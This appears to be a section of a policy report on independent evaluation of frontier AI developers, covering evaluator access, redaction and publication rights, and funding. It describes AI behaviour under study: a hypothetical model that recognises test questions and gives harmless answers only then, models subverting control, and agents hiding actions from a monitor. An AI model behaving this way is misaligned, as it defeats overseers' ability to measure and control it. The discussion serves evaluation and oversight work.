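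Anthropic tried a broader review of documents in the same year. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe on their own initiative to be very low but not negligible. METR, which also saw unpublished evidence, agreed about the level of risk in its own review but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. This is more useful to readers than a plain endorsement, because they learn that a reviewer who found faults in the reasoning still accepted the conclusion. Sharing internal records exposes the developer to broader risks than giving API access, since the records can contain trade secrets, security weaknesses and personal data.

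Interviews help a tester find out which records to ask for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Interviews can also establish whether people follow a written procedure in practice. However, staff can be wrong or cautious, and a developer that chooses the interviewees can steer the tester away from critics. Interviews also carry a risk for the developer, because an offhand remark could reveal more than any document it would have agreed to hand over.

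### OpenAI's pilots of testing during training

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

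Apollo agreed to send six people for four months. Its subject is subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, under control. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had already set out four claims that a developer should be able to make:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
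- No model attempted it during use inside the company.
- Somebody would detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News reports that in the pilot, Apollo can see relevant code, datasets and the results of training runs, including rewards and any available reasoning. It can also send questions to intermediate checkpoints. These rights apply only to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material that is technically infeasible to share or that would endanger security or intellectual property, but not simply because it looks bad.

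METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR had said in October that testers should ideally have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

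Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many old transcripts. Transluce calls this "not comparable" to an employee's access. It can ask for more, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This term is easy to include and valuable, because readers can then tell a question that Transluce overlooked from one it could not pursue. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

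The limits on staff interviews have drawn particular criticism. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others, and Von Arx says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied, according to Boise State Public Radio, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, and thinks this could discourage other staff from talking.

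By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were openly disputing their arrangement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, responded that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, including its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

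Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so part of the disagreement may be about timing. OpenAI had described Apollo's work as having two stages, but in November it listed "selected public and unreleased models" as part of the first, which is hard to reconcile with access to only one part of one run. If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could say something about whether that run rewarded subversion but very little about the other three claims.

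### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Access should increase with the level, and can extend to model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and the allocation of computing power. An auditor who knows how all the computing power was used could notice an undisclosed training run.

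At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The proposal describes this as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 requires more still, and AAL-4 requires enough for an auditor to rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

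OpenAI's pilots don't fit neatly into this scale. The assessors see much non-public material, as AAL-2 would require, but each examines only a narrow question. thezvi objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and an audit of the whole company would have to include that.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its model or the software around it. Continuing access therefore has an advantage over a single deep visit.

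### What each level permits a tester to conclude

Suppose a developer claims that its small, cheap model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. A tester builds 100 practice networks, and the model breaks into none of them. A single success would have refuted the claim at any level of access, but what the tester can conclude from the failures depends on the level of access. Each row of the table assumes that the tester also has the access in the rows above.

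| Access | What 100 failures permit the tester to conclude | What could still make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | Customers who ask in similar ways will probably fail | A filter or a refusal hid the ability |
| API with safeguards relaxed | The filters were not hiding it | The model's training to refuse hid it |
| Helpful-only model | The model fails even when it complies | It failed on purpose, or the tester's tools held it back |
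| Written reasoning | The model showed no sign of holding back | It held back without writing so |
| Checkpoints | None of the sampled versions had the ability | A version between the samples had it, or later training adds it |
| Fine-tuning | Modest extra training does not produce it | An attacker with more money or skill trains the model better |
| Documents and test records | The developer's own tests agree | The records are wrong or incomplete |
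| Staff interviews | The people who ran the tests know of no contrary result | The tester met the wrong people, or they kept quiet |

The number of attempts also limits what the tester can conclude. A model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 independent attempts in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a tester who sees 100 failures cannot rule out a success rate just under 3% at the usual 95% confidence. An attacker who made 100 attempts at 3% odds would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model refused 70 of the tasks on the public API, only 30 would measure its ability, and the highest rate the tester could not exclude would rise to nearly 10%. The developer's records might add 3,000 failed attempts and lower that rate to about 0.1%, provided that the tester trusts the records and the tasks were equally hard.

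No level of access lets a tester conclude that the model lacks the ability. A careful tester could write at most that the model failed these tasks with these tools after this much fine-tuning. A narrower claim needs less access. If the developer had claimed only that ordinary customers could not use the product to break into networks, API tests with some safeguards relaxed might have been enough.

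### Short notice, few people and capped queries

Evaluators often can't use the access they have on paper. SecureBio's four days with Astra were an extreme case, but Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. A team with so little warning will mostly rerun its existing tests, which are also the ones a developer is most likely to have prepared for. Some developers also limit the volume of testing. An answer in the Future of Life Institute survey describes evaluators who had higher quotas than ordinary customers but still faced caps, such as on requests per minute.

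The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had more material than it could analyze itself. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and return visits brought the total to six. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged in their report that the volume of material forced them to hand much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More colleagues and a few more weeks would probably have helped the team, but more records would not have helped much.

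Time also limited the review of Anthropic's sabotage report, even though completeness took priority over speed. The report's writers thought more discussion could have settled some of their disagreements with the reviewers, but they published without waiting for consensus.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat these as common problems and warn that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous and their results less certain. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means. A developer and an evaluator could therefore both cite the code to support very different contracts.

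### Is access evidence?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared in late September, soon after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give outsiders access. It argues the claim in its title and asks how to ensure that the promised access leads to useful results. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests judging this the way scientists read each other's papers, by asking what the evaluators measured and which claims the measurement supports. OpenAI similarly wants evaluation reports to specify the claim a test was designed to support, because the tools around a model can change how well it performs.

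Models that recognise tests give the thesis its best support. *The limits of black box evaluations* describes a hypothetical model that can tell whether a question belongs to the evaluation. If it does, the model passes the question to a component that returns a harmless answer. Otherwise, it uses its full abilities. No number of clean answers on the test would reveal this. The example is artificial, but the worry is practical. NPR quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as writing that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

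Apollo Research (2026) starts from the same problem and concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including "white-box" access to the inside of the model. The two positions are compatible, because a tester who cannot trust a model's answers needs something else to examine, and only the developer can provide it. Withholding access can prevent some evidence from ever appearing, though granting it doesn't guarantee that testers will find any.

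The thesis also applies much better to clean results than to evidence of bad behavior. How much a clean result shows depends on the quality of the tests, the time available and whether the model was trying. One genuine transcript of a model disabling its monitor is evidence even if the tester had only a week and poor tools. Developers would therefore be wrong to take the Brookings title as a reason to offer testers less.

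The parties can avoid much of the trouble by agreeing, before work starts, on which claim the access should allow the tester to check. Apollo's four claims were public before its pilot began, so outsiders could judge the terms without waiting for a report. According to Infobae, Nightingale's researchers compared the claims with the access and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

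## Who can block or edit the findings

If Apollo cannot reach a conclusion, its agreement with OpenAI lets it say so publicly and list the questions it could not assess. Evaluators have often had weaker rights. In June 2026, METR (2026) opened its summary of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR's access included the model's raw reasoning, so OpenAI had a lot to protect. But readers of the summary can't tell whether METR had wanted to write anything more.

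### From approval to notice

A developer has the most control over a report when the whole text needs its approval. It can refuse because the report contains a secret, because the tone is harsh, or without giving a reason. It can also delay its answer, and approval two months after a launch is not much better than refusal. Outright refusals are probably rare, because an evaluator that knows it needs approval will write a draft it expects the developer to accept.

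A right to review for accuracy and secrets is narrower. It lets the developer correct errors and remove confidential material, but not object to a finding just because it is embarrassing. In November 2025, OpenAI gave these two purposes for its reviews and named METR's report on GPT-5 among the publications that had passed review. The cuts to that report were modest. METR's Lucas Sato said they covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, and that none of them affected the conclusions.

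This right is a problem because people disagree about what is accurate. A company may sincerely believe that "the model often lies" is wrong and "the model sometimes gives misleading answers" is correct. If the agreement lets the company settle that disagreement, the right works much like a right to approve the whole text. OpenAI's phrase was "review and approve", so its practice combined both rights.

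How much a developer can hide by redacting a report depends on what the agreement lets it cut and whether the evaluator may tell readers about the cuts. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public from METR's November 2026 report on the company. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material, according to METR's redaction statement, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

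METR and Redwood Research had less freedom when they tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents that summer. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The summary still described a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, but readers cannot tell what else the full report contained.

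Under a notice-only arrangement, the developer sees the text shortly before publication and may comment, but can't suppress anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* came closest to this, though METR first wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, and each company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

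An evaluator can also censor itself, whatever the agreement permits. METR left some unflattering claims out of the *Frontier Risk Report* because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful editor might have cut them anyway. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is a greater loss because a report on four competitors is the obvious place to compare them. METR and Redwood made similar choices in their report on the Hugging Face break-in. They told Reuters that they had edited its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, and that their judgement calls were influenced by fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They stood by the findings of both reports.

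A developer can also keep evidence from the public without redacting anything, by writing the main report itself and asking the evaluator to review it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no visible redactions, but it relied on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used AI models and on other internal evidence, all of which it only summarised. METR noted in its review that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, and that METR had not considered whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate.

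In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey's sample size and framing. Two months earlier, Anthropic had given METR the unredacted version of a different report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed both its argument and the redactions in the public version. This is a good model for reports that developers write themselves, because a reviewer who has seen both versions can tell readers whether the redacted parts matter.

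### OpenAI's contract clauses

The best public evidence on the wording of such agreements is an appendix that OpenAI published in November 2025. It contains illustrative excerpts from agreements with outside groups that test models before release. Two of the excerpts concern a "Supplier" and its "Work Product", while the other concerns a "Researcher" and "Proprietary Information". They may therefore come from different contracts, and an evaluator bound by one excerpt may not have had the protection of another.

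The publications clause lets the evaluator use its work for non-commercial research, teaching and academic publication, provided that it does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. The evaluator must also submit the work for OpenAI's review and written approval before "any publication or disclosure", which gives OpenAI a veto. OpenAI says it reviews texts for secrets and factual errors, but the clause does not limit it to those grounds or set a deadline. "Disclosure" also seems to cover a private warning to another evaluator, or to a government that had not legally compelled the evaluator to speak.

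**Outputs of unreleased models.** The same clause treats OpenAI's non-public models and everything they produce as confidential, including the evaluator's own work if it used those models. The restriction depends on whether OpenAI has released the model by the proposed publication date, so a launch can free some results. However, the definition includes individual "versions and snapshots". OpenAI may never release a helpful-only model or a checkpoint from the middle of training, so results from these could stay confidential long after customers have the finished product. An evaluator that negotiates for deeper access may therefore be able to publish very little of the extra information it gains.

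The contract's confidentiality clause covers information about OpenAI's business and technology, the evaluator's work product, and the contract's own terms. If OpenAI blocked a report, the evaluator could not quote the clause that let OpenAI do so. OpenAI has not always insisted on this secrecy, since METR has told readers about OpenAI's approval rights. The clause exempts information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, so evaluators can probably now discuss the passages that OpenAI published.

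Under the excerpt about researchers, each piece of information stops being confidential two years after OpenAI disclosed it, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. Much of what an evaluator learns about how a company trains its models could qualify, so the two-year limit may never apply to the most sensitive material.

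The researcher excerpt is more permissive about released models. Evaluators don't need written approval to include results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available in a non-commercial research publication. The excerpt also permits disclosures required by law or a court order, as long as the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

### What an evaluator could publish, and when

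Suppose that on 1 March 2027 OpenAI gives an evaluator a model that it will release on 1 April, a helpful-only version that it will never release, and a memo on how it trained them. In 100 test runs, the version due for release hides a mistake from the user 8 times, and the helpful-only version 20 times. Judging by the memo, the model may hide mistakes because training rewarded it for appearing to finish its tasks.

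| Date | Under the publications clause | Under the researcher excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027, before release | Nothing without written approval | Nothing without written approval |
| 15 April 2027, after release | Still nothing without written approval, although the 8% result no longer comes from a non-public model | The 8% result, in a non-commercial research publication |
| April 2029, two years later | No change | Also the 20% result and the memo, apart from anything that is still a trade secret |

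Other parts of the agreements could change these answers. Even in the researcher's case, OpenAI might argue that the 8% result came from testing before release rather than from the public product. A cautious evaluator would rerun the 100 tests on the public version in April and probably get a slightly different number.

By 2029 OpenAI would almost certainly have replaced the model, so the 20% result would be mainly of historical interest. People deciding whether to use the model in April 2027 would have seen at most the 8% figure, without an explanation, and might not have known that the evaluator had one.

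An evaluator that expects a refusal can test the model independently after release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR occasionally does this, and that its reports on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen had no company involvement. Such reports need nobody's approval, but they come after the launch and can't draw on the helpful-only version or the memo.

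### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Reuters reports that Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their findings, but that developers should be able to protect sensitive information. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter that month listing minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

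The companies seem to have been much less generous in private negotiations. On 13 October, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions. They said the companies had wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

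Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work and established a relationship with the company. The reply confirms much of the story. Inexperience is a sensible reason for Anthropic to comment on a new evaluator's draft, but a weaker reason for a veto, since Anthropic could publish its corrections alongside the report.

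OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Either this practice was new or OpenAI described it too favourably. It had required approval of METR's post in June, and the evaluators of its monitoring system that summer could not independently disclose redactions.

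METR published its own proposal on 14 October. According to a Reuters report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. In three investigations, METR would examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour; whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected; and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

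These are moderate terms, since METR accepted that developers would redact some material and wanted readers to know about the redactions. Prompt publication may matter just as much, because a company that can't block a report may still be able to delay it until after the decision it was meant to inform.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. If the unnamed source is right, Anthropic had begun to make concessions before the Reuters story appeared, so the story may not explain the agreement. Amodei's promise and the researchers' letter were already public by then, which made a strict approval clause awkward to defend.

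### Anthropic's three tiers and its agreement with METR

Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators, with more access and stronger publication rights at the higher levels.

| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | SecureBio | What it needs for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Two | None named | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge publicly |
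| Three | METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier two |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the chapter's predecessor. CNA reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after this review. This makes sense as a way to build trust, but it gives SecureBio an incentive to write a favourable review, which is also subject to Anthropic's veto. Anthropic could weaken that incentive by publishing its conditions for expanding access and rights in advance and stating that a favourable review isn't one of them.

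METR's terms are much better. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with alignment colleagues. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly describe and dispute them as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

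Accounts of the agreement differ on how it treats three categories of information: customer data, legally privileged information (such as confidential advice from the company's lawyers) and model architecture, meaning the model's internal design. The fuller CNA report describes all three as off limits to METR. According to the UA.News summary and an earlier version of the CNA story, Anthropic can have this information removed from a report. The earlier CNA version also limits the architecture category to "certain" details.

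The difference matters because METR can warn readers about a gap in its report only if it knows what is missing. If METR has seen a design document and Anthropic removes the passage about it, METR can write that the passage was important to its conclusion. If METR never sees the document, it can say only that it did not see one. Both accounts could be correct, since Anthropic might withhold most of this material and redact any that METR sees anyway.

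The right to dispute redactions also depends on METR's willingness to use it. No independent body decides whether a redaction falls within the agreed categories, so METR's remedy is to complain publicly about a company whose offices it works in. In May, METR acknowledged that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions in the *Frontier Risk Report*, partly to maintain working relationships. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

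### The first reports

There is little evidence yet of how the new terms work in practice. METR's list of publications, which runs to 5 November, includes two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing that METR presents as the first product of the October agreement. METR had deep access and interviewed employees for its 5 November report on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that project began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

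The November report is still a useful test of a broad redaction right. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up. It also wrote that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic could not have welcomed that finding shortly before selling shares to the public, but the published report included it.

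However, Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. Anthropic also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. METR supplied a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A well-informed person who saw all of it might therefore disagree with METR.

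### OpenAI's terms of November 2026

OpenAI negotiated separately with each of its four assessors, so it has no single equivalent of the METR agreement. Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on testing, internal use and the chances of detecting subversion. According to the announcement that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

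"Confidential information" covers much more than the three categories Anthropic agreed with METR. The ban on removing findings because they are unfavourable is welcome but hard to enforce, because embarrassing facts about how a company trains its models are often confidential too. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction will probably protect readers better, since nobody has to prove why OpenAI made the redaction.

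Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says the team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs. If it couldn't get the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

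This rule has some advantages, since employees misremember things and a formal statement from the company is better evidence than an informal remark. But it gives OpenAI a veto over testimony when no document records what happened, which is when testimony matters most. Asking for an attestation could also reveal who had talked. METR's October proposal for private interviews addresses part of this problem, though a private interview is of limited use if the evaluator can't publish what it hears.

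Transluce can't share results about internal-only models with the public. This is a serious restriction because outsiders have no other way to study those models. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. Some variation is reasonable for four different projects, but all four assessors should have the basic right to disclose that a redaction exists.

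The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They may be bitter about losing their jobs, but they worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and know how such negotiations go. Apollo's right to list the questions it could not assess is the best answer to their criticism so far, and Apollo's reports will show whether it uses that right in any detail.

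### Whether the companies need this control

The developers have a strong case for protecting some trade secrets. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) published in full, McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's November report. McCandlish argued that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

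The roadmap argument has merit, even though it is convenient for Anthropic. If a training method doubles the pace of progress, describing it in a safety report would work against the goal of reducing risk. The argument is much weaker for facts that show how fast a company is moving but not how it does so. Outsiders can't tell which of these two kinds of information Anthropic mostly removed.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators need more than the freedom to state their own conclusions. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. An accountant can give a short opinion because other accountants agree on how to reach one. Without that agreement,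 an evaluator's conclusion depends heavily on its own judgement, and other experts need to see the evidence to challenge it. On this argument, redacting evidence would be nearly as damaging as vetoing conclusions, at least until the methods improve.

Concern about misuse is a separate reason for secrecy, and evaluators largely share it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED) for an international network of government evaluators, recommends openness by default, but advises evaluators to withhold dangerous datasets, techniques for defeating safeguards, and enough of their test questions to stop developers from training on them. It does not list developers' commercial secrets among these exceptions. It also leaves the decision to the evaluator, so the risk of misuse justifies withholding some details but not giving the company control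 over the report.

The guidance also suggests a partial solution for trade secrets: the public can receive a safe version, trusted bodies such as governments a fuller one, and the developer the complete findings. Anthropic could have let a government institute read the unredacted November report without revealing sensitive details to competitors. The public would still have had to trust somebody, but it would have had a second opinion on METR's reading of the evidence. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, and that the report still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. Developers might resist showing their secrets to another outsider, but the decision would no longer rest with the party that has the most to hide.

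Control over publication does little to keep evaluators from taking secrets to rivals, because a person who joins a competitor still has the knowledge even if the company has blocked every report. Other precautions address the problem more directly. METR (2026) says it restricts information about non-public models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models only by codename. During the test of OpenAI's monitoring system, the two evaluators worked on site accompanied by OpenAI staff, and the devices they used never left the premises. A developer that wants more protection could ask for a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor, which would not affect readers.

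Architecture is the hardest of Anthropic's three categories to justify. Customer data is seldom relevant to whether a model is dangerous, and legal privilege is a familiar protection, although a company could abuse it by sending awkward documents through its lawyers. A model's design, however, can directly affect risk. Many safety measures rely on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and those monitors would catch less if a new design let the model do more of its thinking without writing it down. An evaluator that could not discuss the design would have trouble explaining why it had lost confidence in the monitoring. Anthropic could meet this objection by letting METR describe the consequences of a design choice without revealing the design, and the narrower wording about "certain" details may already allow that.

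Good publication rights also don't give six people enough time. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues, in comments published by Global Security Mag, that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He adds that six people with an employee's access also have an employee's volume of documents to read. His criticism is fair if the aim is to cover the whole company, but it applies less to a report that claims only to have investigated particular questions. METR is also free to tell readers what it did not have time to examine.

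METR can't easily send more people. Its website names 25 technical staff, and the team at Anthropic is equivalent to about a quarter of them. Teams of that size at four developers would take 24 people. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If developers also barred evaluators from working at two companies at once, as some have discussed, METR could not share its most experienced people between companies to make up for the shortage.

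## Who pays for the evaluation and who picks the evaluator

Whoever pays an evaluator can stop paying, and often also decides who gets the work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that many evaluators are so small that their survival could depend on one company's fees. METR is an exception, because it is short of people but not of money. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

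| Way of paying | Who can end the money | Who holds the selection right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the tested company | The company | The company | Anthropic and Faculty |
| Free model credits | The company | The company | The tokens that developers give METR |
| Philanthropy | The donors | The company decides whom to admit; donors decide whom to fund | METR |
| Pooled industry fund | The contributing companies | The fund's managers, if the companies agree to admit whoever they pick | The AI Safety Fund, in part |
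| Public money | The government | The government, if it can compel access; otherwise it needs the company's consent | The UK AI Security Institute |

As long as testing is voluntary, the developer has the final say over which evaluators get access, regardless of who pays. Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to independence at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Funding matters more after a harsh report, because an evaluator that depends on the developer's fees could lose both its income and its access, while one funded by donations could lose only its access.

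### Fees, credits and donations

OpenAI offers all of its outside assessors payment in money, subsidised use of its models, or both. Some assessors decline on principle. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results.

A developer's promise to pay whatever the findings rules out the crudest kind of bribe, but it doesn't cover the next contract. Suppose an evaluator with a budget of $5 million earns $2 million of it from one developer. After a damning report, the developer can pay every invoice in full and hire another evaluator the next year without breaking its promise. The first evaluator would then have to lay off perhaps a third of its staff. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit can slide into rubber-stamping, perhaps without anyone noticing the bias.

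Free credits can't be spent like cash, but an evaluator can still depend on them. METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that withdrew them would disrupt work that had nothing to do with its own models. METR could presumably afford to buy many tokens with its $71 million in commitments, but it describes the free supply as significant.

METR relies on donations and refuses any made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. With this many donors, METR could survive losing any one of them. However, donors have opinions about AI too, and an evaluator whose supporters mostly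 worry about catastrophe has some incentive to keep finding reasons to worry. Critics of METR usually allege the opposite, that it is biased toward understating the risks.

### Pools, levies and public money

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Brundage and colleagues list several possibilities. Insurers could pay, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Business customers in sensitive industries could pay, a regulator could run a fund, or an independent body could collect a levy from the whole industry. There is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, so the proposal recommends more research instead of choosing one.

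A levy would not need to be large. If two developers each had $50 billion in annual revenue, a 0.1% charge would raise $100 million a year in total. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million, which is the same order of magnitude.

Industries have pooled money for inspection before. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The TÜV organisations, which now certify cars and medical devices, began with this association. The owners wanted inspections to work because their own boilers could kill them. AI developers share some of that interest, but the harm from a bad model may fall mostly on other people.

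Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies plan a joint body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded mainly by fees and fines from the firms it oversees, but a government agency supervises it, and brokers can't switch to another examiner. The AI body would be a trade association if it had neither government supervision nor a rule against firms choosing their own examiner.

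Public funding replaces an evaluator's commercial dependence with a political one. A government can cut the evaluator's budget, or may prefer not to embarrass a company it regards as a national asset.

### Anthropic and Faculty

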